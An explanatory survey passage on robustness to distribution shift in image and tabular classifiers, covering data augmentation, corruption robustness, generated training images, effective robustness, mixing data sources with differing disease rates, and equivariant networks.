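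Augmentation applies the invariance only to the training examples. Given 7 with the label "no", it adds −7 with the label "no", which doesn't help with 8. Suppose the inputs come only from the 50 positive numbers that the true rule labels "no", and the learner has been trained on 20 of them. It must return one of the candidate rules, so it has to label 50 of the 80 remaining positive numbers "yes". Of those 80, 30 could come up in use. If all rules are equally likely, the learner will be wrong about $50 \times 30/80 = 18.75$ of those 30 on average. If the 50 possible inputs are equally common, that is an error rate of 37.5%. Shao and colleagues see such results as some theoretical support for methods that adapt a model to the inputs it receives in use.

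Augmentation can do harm if no available rule labels both the original and the transformed pictures correctly. In another of their examples, the photographs show land birds on land and water birds on water, and the augmentation swaps the backgrounds. The learner has only two rules to choose from. One labels all birds on water as water birds, and the other labels them all as land birds. Plain ERM needs only one labelled photograph to find the correct rule. After augmentation, every photograph appears with both backgrounds and the same label, so each rule is right about exactly half of the pictures and the learner can't choose between them. In such cases, the best learners need to know which pictures are the originals.

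The harm here is to accuracy on the original kind of photograph. If the land birds and water birds swapped backgrounds, the rule selected by ERM would get every picture wrong. A developer who expects the backgrounds to change would learn from the augmented data that neither rule is good enough and that the classifier needs rules that depend on the bird.

Many transformations that developers use don't form a group. Cropping doesn't, because it can't be undone. Rotations of up to 10 degrees don't either, because combining them can produce a larger rotation, and 18 in a row can turn a 6 into a 9. Shao and colleagues extend some of their results to such sets, but they leave open how to state guarantees for augmentation with arbitrary transformations.

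### From one corruption to another

Developers rarely know exactly how new images will differ from those a model was trained on, so it matters whether training on one kind of change prepares the model for others. Researchers have studied this with image corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog, which alter a picture without changing what it shows.

Early results were discouraging. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on one kind of noise did not become robust to another. In 2019, Yin and colleagues reported that training with random pixel noise made models better at handling corruptions of fine detail (high frequencies) but worse at handling some that alter broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies), such as fog.

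Later methods seemed to do better. AugMix, for example, applies chains of common transformations to copies of an image and blends the results. Its developers and others tested such methods on datasets like CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to CIFAR-10's small photographs. They excluded the test corruptions from the training augmentations so that a good score would reflect robustness to unseen corruptions. Several methods achieved large improvements.

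Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that leaving the exact test corruption out of training isn't enough to show that a network generalises to unseen corruptions. They trained networks on one type of transformation at a time, never on motion blur, and tested them on images with motion blur. Networks trained on geometric transformations did much better than a network trained on clean images, but those trained on colour changes did no better. The reason is probably that training overlaid several transformed copies of each image, and an image overlaid with a slightly shifted copy of itself looks blurred.

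To measure such similarities, they used the last internal representation of a trained network, written here as $\phi(x)$. A transformation $t$ is represented by the average change it makes,

$$v(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\phi(t(x)) - \phi(x)\right]$$

and the distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption is

$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert v(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[v(c)] \right\rVert$$

where $A$ is a large random sample of the transformations that the scheme produces and $c$ ranges over random instances of the corruption. The distance is small if even one transformation in the sample comes close to the corruption.

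Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum instead of the average because networks in another experiment needed only occasional examples of a corruption to handle it. They trained the networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (which scatters bright and dark pixels over an image) and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was almost zero. CLIP's accuracy on a concept, by contrast, kept rising with the number of training examples. This may be because a network can use pictures of any class to learn to ignore noise, but needs separate examples for each new concept.

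In the main comparison, they formed all $2^9 = 512$ subsets of nine common transformations, five geometric and four that affect colour. For each subset, they compared its distance to each corruption with the error of a network trained on it. Smaller distances generally went with smaller errors. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. The correlation was low for changes in brightness, possibly because the representation doesn't capture them well.

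This correlation may partly reflect variety, since a larger subset produces more kinds of image and is likely to come closer to every corruption. But the distances also depend on which transformations the subset includes. Including "solarize", a transformation that creates bright pixels, greatly reduced the distance to impulse noise but had little effect on the distance to motion blur. The pattern was reversed for sideways shifts.

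Mintun and colleagues then built a new set of corruptions far from the original 15 by the same measure. Augmentation schemes designed for robustness did much worse on these, although some still beat the baseline. Robustness therefore carries over to unseen corruptions, but mainly to similar ones. Image generators had a similar limit when they drew circles of unfamiliar sizes.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to corruption robustness and cites studies that found consistent improvements. A developer reading these results should check how closely the augmentations resemble the test corruptions, because a high score on a fixed list of corruptions may come from a few chance similarities, such as the one between overlaid copies of an image and motion blur.

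Changes outside the laboratory are usually harder to imitate. At a new camera site, the vegetation, the viewing angle and the animals' behaviour can all differ, and adding noise or blur to old photographs reproduces none of these changes. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on mirrored and recoloured photographs, but it did much worse at new locations. They didn't measure the effect of these augmentations separately, so the augmentations may still have helped.

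Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods on synthetic and real datasets. Both simple and learned augmentation greatly improved on ERM in many cases, but no method was best for all datasets and shifts. This would be expected if each augmentation encodes a guess about which factors will change. For example, varying colour helps when colours change, but helps little when the animals in the images face a different direction.

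### If the developer had every transformation

If each augmentation covers one kind of change, a complete set might cover them all. Vuong and colleagues prove a version of this. In their model, a picture is

$$x = \psi(z_c, z_e, u)$$

where $z_c$ stands for the causal factors, which determine how likely each label is, $z_e$ stands for environmental factors, which may correlate with the label but don't affect it, and $u$ is noise. For the ecologists, $z_c$ would describe the animal and $z_e$ its surroundings. A transformation preserves the relevant information if it changes only $z_e$ and $u$, or replaces $z_c$ with a value that gives every label the same probability.

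The theorem assumes that the training domains together include every value of $z_c$, that there is unlimited data from each domain, and that two pictures can look identical only if they have the same label probabilities. Under these assumptions, if a model is optimal on all the training domains and on every version of them that a label-preserving transformation can produce, it is optimal on every domain the model of the data allows. The proof uses the fact that these transformations can change $z_e$ to any other value, so having all of them is equivalent to having training domains that contain every combination of $z_c$ and $z_e$.

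In the four-by-four grid of species and backgrounds, the ecologists would need only four transformations, one to swap in each kind of background. Applying these to one photograph of each species would produce all sixteen combinations. If there were ten factors with ten values each, and only the species affected the label, ninety transformations, such as "set the weather to fog", would be enough to vary the other nine factors. Applying nine of them in a row, one for each factor, can produce any of the billion possible settings for each species.

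Augmentation would need only ninety transformations to cover the ten billion combinations, but the ecologists would have to be able to apply each one to any photograph without altering the animal's identity. This is easy for brightness but much harder for viewing angle, because a picture of a coyote taken from the front doesn't show its back. They would also have to know all the factors in advance, because a set of transformations that leaves out dirty lenses gives no protection against them.

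The theorem doesn't cover how well a model would do with only some of the transformations. The transformations also can't supply missing values of $z_c$, since the ecologists can't produce a picture of a lynx by changing the background behind a coyote. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, whereas a model would train on only a sample of the billions of pictures, even if every combination were available.

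Vuong and colleagues call access to all such transformations impractical. Their experiments compared other kinds of methods, so they don't test the result for augmentation. The equivalence is still useful because it shows where the difficulty lies. A developer who can't collect enough domains can use transformations instead, but finding and implementing the right ones requires much the same knowledge of how the world varies. Vuong and colleagues note that some researchers now use large pretrained models to produce the transformed pictures, with promising results.

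### Generated training images

A generative model trained on a collection of images can produce new ones. A developer can add these to the training data, labelling each with the class requested from the generator. Whether the images can contain anything new depends on the data the generator was trained on.

Kua and Song studied generators that learned only from the classifier's own training images. Neither the generators nor the classifiers were pretrained. The comparison covered four kinds of generator, four kinds of classifier and six datasets, two of them medical. It also included traditional augmentation, which added the same number of cropped, mirrored or otherwise altered copies of real images.

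The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, when one generated image is added for each real one. Swin-T is a vision transformer. The weak generator is a variational autoencoder, which produces blurry images, and the strong one is a score-based model, which works much like a diffusion model. Figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

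| Classifier | Share of real images used | Real images only | With weak generator | With strong generator | With traditional augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 51.07 | 49.00 | 55.39 | 55.56 |
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 76.66 | 72.62 | 75.85 | 76.85 |
| Swin-T | 20% | 28.84 | 31.42 | 37.02 | 31.80 |
| Swin-T | 100% | 58.66 | 58.63 | 64.47 | 61.41 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 20% | 24.57 | 23.08 | 26.99 | 24.67 |
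| ConvNeXt-V2 | 100% | 41.92 | 42.48 | 51.43 | 46.55 |

Generated images raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. The same strong generator improved ResNet-18 by more than four points when real images were scarce and made it slightly worse when all of them were available. Traditional augmentation achieved most of the largest gains across the whole study, although in the table it often falls well short of the strong generator. Some of the improvement over real images alone may come from longer training. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so doubling the data also doubled the training steps. This doesn't affect the comparison between generated images and traditional augmentation.

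A theoretical bound helps to explain why the results go both ways. Let $P$ be the real distribution, $G$ the generator's distribution and $\alpha$ the number of generated images per real image. The bound on the classifier's excess risk (how far its risk lies above that of the best available classifier) includes the term

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\, d_{\text{TV}}(P, G)$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $G$ give to any one event. Another term shrinks as the training set grows. Generated images can therefore help by adding examples and hurt by adding the wrong kind. The possible gain is also never larger than the excess risk of the classifier trained on real images alone, which may be why the most accurate classifier in the table, ResNet-18 with all the real images, had little to gain.

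Kua and Song could not calculate the total variation distance, so they estimated a lower bound from the differences between their classifiers' errors on real and generated images. With all the CIFAR-100 images, the estimate was 0.70 for the weak generator and 0.08 for the strong one. On five of the six datasets, generators with higher estimates tended to help less.

However, the bound doesn't predict the size of the gains. A simplified form of it improves only if the distance is small compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is less than 0.005 for 50,000 images. Even the strong generator is far from meeting this condition, yet it improved ConvNeXt-V2 by 9.5 points.

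Having fewer real images also makes the generator worse. When Kua and Song kept only 20% of CIFAR-100, the estimated minimum for the strong generator rose from 0.08 to 0.31. A developer with little data may therefore have more to gain from generated images but also have a less accurate generator.

All these tests used ordinary test images from the same source as the training data, so they don't measure accuracy on an unseen distribution. Images from a generator without outside knowledge give the classifier no information about the world beyond the training set, but they do reflect the assumptions built into the generator's architecture and training objective. Kua and Song can't separate the benefit of these assumptions from the benefit of repeating the training data in another form.

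Such assumptions could in principle help with new combinations. Sethi and colleagues' diffusion models, for example, could draw some pairs of shapes and colours that were missing from their training data. If a generator had learned in the same way to combine animals with backgrounds, it could draw a coyote in snow after seeing coyotes only in scrub. But the developer would need a way to ask for that combination, and the generators in Kua and Song's study accepted only a class label. The classifier might also be able to infer the combination from the same data without the generated images.

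A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion contains outside information because it was trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It could probably draw a coyote in snow for ecologists who had never photographed one. Several studies have found that such images improve classifiers, but the gain may come more from the generator's training pictures than from generating new ones.

One way to check is to search that training data for relevant real pictures and train on those instead. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng and colleagues found that retrieved pictures worked better than generated ones. Kua and Song cite this study and an earlier one as evidence that retrieved pictures can match or beat generated images on benchmarks of natural photographs. A generator may still be useful if privacy or licensing rules make the original pictures unavailable,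 or if the training data lacks the combination a developer needs. Otherwise, the ecologists would do better to search the training data for real photographs of coyotes in snow before generating any.

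## When does adding data sources help, and when does it hurt?

Suppose the ecologists find labelled camera-trap photographs that another organisation took in other forests. These would show real changes in vegetation, light and viewing angle that augmentation can't easily imitate. But training on them could also make the classifier worse, even at the sites where they were taken.

To judge a new data source, researchers have to separate gains in robustness from general gains in accuracy. A better classifier usually makes fewer mistakes everywhere, so higher accuracy at a new site doesn't prove that the model is more robust to distribution shift.

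### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how accuracy on ordinary test data relates to accuracy after a distribution shift. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on data from one and tested every model on both. They plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the ordinary data. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to vision transformers.

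Most of the plots showed a nearly straight line, though in theory two models with the same ordinary accuracy could perform very differently on shifted data. The table gives the $R^2$ for some of these lines, where 1 means every point lies exactly on the line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected in much the same way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, collected in much the same way | 0.996 |
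| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps (models pretrained on ImageNet) | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Camera traps (models trained from scratch) | New cameras | 0.536 |

Changing a model's architecture, settings, length of training or number of training examples moved it along the line but rarely off it. More data from the same source therefore improved accuracy on the shifted data only as much as the line predicted.

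Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise. Suppose the inputs with each of two labels form a round cloud in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and it also moves the centres in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that a classifier chose without knowing about it, so the random movement hardly affects accuracy. For every linear classifier, the two accuracies then satisfy

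$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ spreads out accuracies close to 0% and 100%, and the lines in the real plots were also straighter on this scale. With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, the value in one of their simulations, a classifier with 90% ordinary accuracy would have about 82% after the shift, and one with 95% would have about 88%.

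In this model, a classifier can rise above the line only if it has information about the random direction. That information could come from data from another distribution, but not from more data from the old one.

Under some shifts, there is no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on the training distribution and its accuracy on the new one. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models that were 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on images from a new hospital.

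### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already defined a measure of how far a model lies above the line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is its ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model.

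Standard ImageNet models typically lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and CLIP models about 6 (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*). A standard model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore score about 63% on ImageNetV2, the plot's vertical axis. A CLIP model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 69%, so its effective robustness would be about 6 points. A model that lost no accuracy would score 75% and have an effective robustness of about 12 points. If a developer improved the standard model to 80% on ImageNet in the usual ways, its point would move up the line and its effective robustness would stay at zero.

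High effective robustness isn't useful if a model loses too much accuracy to get it. Taori and colleagues tested models given adversarial training, which prepares a network for tiny, deliberately harmful changes to pixels. On one set of near-identical video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But in the networks the researchers could compare directly, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the hardest frames by an average of 8.5 points.

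### Which training data moved models off the line

In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most techniques for making classifiers robust did little for natural shifts, in which the test images are unmodified pictures from a different source. Robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Training on larger and more varied data helped most, but only slightly on ImageNetV2.

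| Extra training data | Model | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet images from 11,000 classes | ResNet152 | 2.1 points |
| 1 billion Instagram images | ResNeXt | 1.5 points |
| 300 million images collected by Google | EfficientNet-L2 | 1.1 points |
| The same 300 million images | ResNet101 | −0.2 points |

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Models with extra training data reached effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there, though some gained far less. Taori and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, from half to a thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell as the subsets got smaller, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change.

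CLIP improved on these results, but it differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. It learned from 400 million images, used captions instead of class labels, had a different loss function and was given text prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues tested the possible causes separately. They matched 463,622 ImageNet photographs with their original text from Flickr, then trained one model on that text and another on the class labels. The two models followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

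Fang and colleagues also did the reverse, using varied images but very little language. They trained a network on the YFCC-15M images without captions, then taught it the ImageNet classes from about 11% of the images, which they labelled using simple word matches in the captions. It was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, with similar effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its training distribution. Captions helped indirectly, because they let developers use varied images from the web without labelling them by hand.

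But data from elsewhere doesn't help with every shift. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet made satellite-image classifiers more accurate, but they stayed on the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on the shifted one. For camera traps, pretrained classifiers fell on a different line from those trained from scratch. They conjecture that this is because ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which is useful when a new camera points in a new direction. Satellite images all show the ground from above, so training on other viewpoints may be of little use.

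### Generalisation or coverage?

A varied training set can help in two ways. A model might learn something general from it, such as to rely on an object's outline more than its texture, which would help even with styles of picture it had never seen. Or the training set might contain the styles that appear in the test. For example, a test of sketches is new to a model trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but a collection of hundreds of millions of web images is likely to contain many sketches.

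Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data wouldn't settle the question, because a collection with no near-copy of a particular violin sketch may still contain a million other sketches.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) selects training images by style. It starts with LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, and builds a classifier to separate natural images, which have fine textures, from renditions such as sketches, paintings and graphics, which have flat or simplified ones. It then uses the classifier to select two training sets, LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition.

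If a CLIP model trained only on natural images did as well on sketches as one trained on the same number of mixed images, that would be good evidence that it generalises. Any shortfall would indicate how much an ordinary CLIP model depends on the sketches in its training data. If the sorting left some sketches in the natural set, the model would seem to generalise better than it does.

Differences between web sources also suggest that coverage matters. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022) trained CLIP models separately on six sources, using 5 to 15 million images from each. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock, a stock-image site, gave the best results on sketches. RedCaps, which contains mostly photographs from Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of objects in unusual positions and settings. LAION and Shutterstock both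 did much better than RedCaps on ImageNet-R.

It seems more likely that each source helped with the changes it had examples of than that variety taught models a single general skill. If models had learned a general skill, we would expect the same sources to do well on every test, and they didn't. The rankings don't prove this explanation, because the sources also differ in other ways, such as caption quality.

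### What happens when developers mix sources

Different sources help with different shifts, but combining them may not give the full benefit of each. Nguyen and colleagues trained one set of CLIP models on 15 million images from YFCC, another on 15 million from LAION, and a third on 7.5 million from each. The line for the mixture lay between the other two, and it moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's as they changed the proportions.

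With a fixed total, every image from one source replaces an image from the other, so we would expect some dilution. But training on all 30 million images gave about the same line, even though this mixture contained every image from the better source. Its lower effective robustness therefore can't be due to missing examples. The better source's share of the training data must matter as well as the number of images it contributes.

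A larger mixture can still be more accurate overall. Even if mixing sources puts a model on a lower line, doubling the data may move it far enough up that line to do better on the shifted test too. A mixture may also be a sensible compromise for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because it should do better on each test than the worst single source.

Nguyen and colleagues found that when they averaged the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model, the combined predictions fell on the same line as a single model trained on equal parts of both datasets. A developer could therefore train a second model on the new source alone, average its outputs with the first model's, and estimate the mixture's line without retraining on all the data.

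### Two hospitals with different disease rates

Adding a source can do more harm than diluting the data if the model can identify an image's source. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 10,000 chest X-rays. 40% of the patients at A have a certain disease, compared with 5% at B. At both hospitals, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own marks on the image.

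A model trained on hospital A alone will learn the rule "a shadow means disease". This rule makes 2,000 mistakes on A's 10,000 images, compared with 4,000 for calling everyone healthy. It would also work at hospital B, where it would correctly classify about 80% of both the sick and the healthy patients.

Now the developer adds hospital B's images. Of the 2,300 patients at B with a shadow, 1,900 are healthy and 400 are sick. A model that recognises B's scanner can make 1,500 fewer mistakes by calling all these patients healthy instead of sick. The table compares the original rule with one that diagnoses the disease only when the image has both a shadow and A's scanner marks.

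| | Shadow only | Shadow and A's scanner marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for sick patients at A | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy for healthy patients at A | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy for sick patients at B | 80% | 0% |
| Accuracy for healthy patients at B | 80% | 100% |
| Total mistakes in 20,000 images | 4,000 | 2,500 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the rule with fewer mistakes, so adding hospital B's data raises average accuracy from 80% to 87.5%. But with that rule, the model misses every sick patient at B.

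If disease rates never changed and all mistakes were equally serious, the new rule would be better. But if an outbreak raised the rate at B to 40%, the new rule would be wrong about 40% of B's patients, while the old one would still be wrong about only 20%. At a third hospital with the same scanner as B, the new rule would classify every patient as healthy.

### Evidence from chest X-rays

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in four public chest X-ray datasets, each with between 100,000 and 243,000 images. Disease rates differed widely between the datasets. An effusion (fluid around the lungs) appeared in 40.3% of the images in one and 6.0% in another. For each of nine labels, they trained a network on one dataset and then on that dataset plus a second. They tested both versions on both datasets and recorded the lowest accuracy among four groups,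 the images with and without the label in each dataset.

Adding the second dataset lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or about 43%. The test favoured added data, because the new images came from the same source as half of the evaluation data. When Compton and colleagues cut the combined dataset to the size of the original, the share of cases where accuracy fell rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the main comparison came from having more images.

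In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for groups whose label could be guessed correctly from the hospital and fell for groups where that guess would be wrong. The networks' internal representations contained the information needed for such guesses, since a simple classifier could use them to tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals that were not in the training data. Another network, given only an 8-by-8-pixel patch of an image, could identify which of the four datasets it came from with 73% accuracy.

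Scanner marks may not explain every drop in accuracy. Adding mostly healthy patients can also make a model less likely to diagnose a disease at either hospital, which would lower accuracy for sick patients even if the images contained no trace of their source. The worst-group accuracies were low in any case, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so many of the models missed most of the sick patients in at least one group.

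One remedy is to balance the data. In the two-hospital example, the developer could discard 8,750 of hospital B's 9,500 healthy patients, leaving 500 sick and 750 healthy. The disease rate would then be 40% at both hospitals. Among B's patients with a shadow, 400 would be sick and about 150 healthy, so ERM would go back to the original rule.

Compton and colleagues balanced their datasets in this way. Balancing improved the result in 45 of the 47 cases where the second dataset had done harm, but the combined data then beat the single dataset in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second dataset had helped, probably because it discarded useful images. Giving images different weights would avoid discarding any, but Compton and colleagues didn't test this.

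Balancing can also fail when no images are lost. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which some features mix the label with a nuisance, a property such as the scanner that shouldn't affect the prediction. In medical terms, suppose one measurement is disease severity plus scanner brightness, and another is severity minus brightness. Adding them cancels the brightness. But if the second is noisier, the best predictor on balanced data gives more weight to the first, so part of the brightness remains in the prediction. This does no harm while brightness and disease are unrelated, but at a hospital where the sickest patients go to the dimmest scanner, it would make them look healthier than they are.

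### More data from a source that changes over time

Like adding a new dataset, collecting more examples from the same source can do harm. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (October 2026), Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko tested the effect of collecting more examples on eight large tables of data, for tasks such as predicting the weather, flight delays and the time a restaurant needs to cook an order. For each task, they kept the test data fixed and increased the training set from 10,000 examples to as many as ten million. The test data usually came from a later period than the training data. For flights, they trained on data from 2016 to 2022 and tested on data from 2024.

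More data improved predictions for most tasks, even under these natural shifts. With larger training sets, however, the results depended on the validation data, the held-out examples developers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. For flights, the standard validation data came from 2023, between the training and test periods. With this kind of validation data, results on the shifted test generally improved or levelled off as the training set grew.

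When Rubachev and colleagues took the validation data from the training period instead, it made little difference with small datasets. But beyond about a million examples, adding data could improve accuracy on the training period while reducing it on the later one. The effect was clearest for neural networks on weather, flight delays and cooking times. LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, was less affected.

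This differs from the pattern Miller and colleagues found, in which more data from the same source improved both accuracies together. A likely reason is that a very large dataset lets a model learn small regularities of the training period that don't last. The results for model size fit this explanation. Larger networks kept improving on data from the training period, especially with more examples, but showed little consistent gain on the shifted tests beyond about 100,000 parameters.

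Rubachev and colleagues also added labelled examples from the validation period to the training data of TabPFN v3.5, a pretrained model that makes predictions from a set of examples in its input. They made the shift more severe for this test. In the flight task, for instance, the older training examples came only from March to December 2020, during the pandemic. The newer examples improved TabPFN's predictions, but adding more of the older ones eventually made them worse. An ordinary neural network that used the newer examples only to select its settings was generally more stable.

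The ecologists could likewise hold back all the photographs from a few cameras and use them to choose between versions of the classifier. Choosing with a random tenth of the photographs would favour a model that had memorised the backgrounds at the existing sites.

### When differences between sources help

In the two-hospital example, the difference in disease rates caused the problem. But Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that large differences between training domains can also help ERM find features that remain reliable elsewhere.

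They tested this on coloured handwritten digits with two possible labels. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so predicting from the digit's shape alone is at most 75% accurate. Colour also predicts the label, but how well depends on the domain. The training data comes in two versions, each with two domains. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other in the first version, and 90% and 50% in the second. In the unseen test domain, it matches only 10% of the time.

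| Colour matches the label in the two training domains | Average match | ERM accuracy in the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 28.3% |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 49.5% |

ERM pools the domains, so the averages explain the improvement. On average, colour is a better guide than shape in the first version (85% against 75%), but shape is slightly better in the second. Even the improved accuracy, 49.5%, is no better than guessing between two labels, and a model that saw the digits only in grey was 64.5% accurate. When Zheng and Teng made the training domains differ even more, accuracy in the unseen domain rose to 56%.

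The differences can therefore help ERM only by changing the pooled data. Two identical domains in which colour matched the label 70% of the time would give ERM the same information as one domain with 90% and another with 50%. Methods that compare the domains can use the differences more directly, but they need their own assumptions. Zheng and Teng also give general theorems, but these don't account for the number of examples in each domain or the flexibility of the model. Their experiments used only synthetic data.

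The X-ray and digit results are compatible because adding hospital B created a link between the scanner and the disease that hospital A's data didn't have, while adding a domain with random colours weakened an existing link. A developer can predict which will happen by counting how often each label occurs with each recognisable property, before and after adding the new source.

### What to check in a new source

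The ecologists might add winter photographs from further north because their own data has no snow. But if a third of their scrub photographs show coyotes and only one in a hundred of the new ones does, a classifier trained on both may learn that snow means "not coyote". It could then be worse at recognising a coyote in snow than a classifier that had never seen snow. A smaller collection with coyotes and hares in both scrub and snow would be more useful, because it would add snow without associating it with either species.

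The effect of adding data also depends on how difficult the task is. In the X-ray study, adding a dataset nearly always improved detection of an enlarged heart but often harmed detection of pneumonia, even though the rates of both conditions varied between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network relies less on clues from the scanner. By the same reasoning, the ecologists should worry more about blurred night pictures than about clear daytime ones.

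They also need to know how the other organisation assigned its labels. If it used "coyote" for every wild dog, similar animals would have different labels in the two collections, and balancing the species would not correct this. Compton and colleagues mention labelling differences as another possible reason their results varied between diseases.

Size is a weaker reason to add a source, because a large collection of irrelevant photographs can dilute a useful one. Selecting part of a source may work better than using all of it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that LAION's developers used an existing CLIP model to filter images from the web, and that new CLIP models trained on the filtered set were more robust to some distribution shifts.

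The ecologists can test a new collection by training the classifier with and without it and comparing the results at cameras that supplied no training data. They should check each species in each setting separately, because average performance can rise, as it did with the two hospitals, even when the classifier stops recognising a species in one setting.

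## Can structure built into the model replace coverage?

If the ecologists mount a new camera slightly crooked, its photographs will be tilted. They could prepare for this by collecting tilted photographs elsewhere, or by rotating the ones they have and training on the copies. Or they could use a network whose output stays the same when the picture rotates, and then they wouldn't need tilted photographs in the training data.

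### What a symmetry removes

A function $f$ is invariant under a group of transformations $G$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } g \in G$$

where $g \cdot x$ is the transformed input. It is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

so that the output changes along with the input. A model that names the species in a photograph should be invariant under small rotations, while one that draws an outline around the animal should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the picture. A model of molecules needs both properties. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same but rotates the force on each atom.

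If rotating a photograph doesn't change its correct label, an invariant model has the same loss on the rotated photograph as on the original. A change in the mix of camera angles then can't affect the model's accuracy, even if none of the angles at the new site appeared in the training data.

An exact symmetry therefore removes one factor from the count, which reduces the ecologists' ten billion combinations to one billion. The other nine factors remain, so the symmetry doesn't help the model recognise a coyote in snow. Removing the background in the same way would require a formula that turns scrub into snow, which the ecologists don't have.

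Symmetries in image networks are also rarely exact. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measures how much a network's output departs from equivariance under very small transformations. Even networks designed to be equivariant were not exactly so, mainly because of aliasing, in which detail too fine for the pixel grid turns into false patterns. Departures were larger on test images and on images from other distributions than on training images. Models of molecules avoid aliasing from the pixel grid because their inputs are the coordinates of atoms.

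### Built-in symmetry and rotated copies

A developer can also teach a network a symmetry through augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches using networks trained to predict the motion of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. Shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, does not change the laws of motion. One network was a standard transformer, and the other was a transformer of similar design with these symmetries built in.

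In the first set of experiments, data was practically unlimited and the training budget ranged from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the usual unit of computation. The equivariant network's error was about half that of the standard one at every budget. If $C$ is the number of FLOPs, the fitted curves are

$$L_{\text{standard}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

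The exponents are too uncertain to show whether the gap narrows with scale. If the estimated exponents were exact, the curves would meet at about $10^{27}$ FLOPs, 100 million times the largest budget tested.

In the second set, the compute budget was fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs, and the data ranged from 2 million to 200 billion distinct tokens (each token was one face of an object's surface). With less data, the standard network fell further behind the equivariant one. Augmentation closed this gap when the network passed through a small dataset thousands of times. It made no difference when the network saw each example only once, so it didn't remove the equivariant network's advantage for a given amount of computation.

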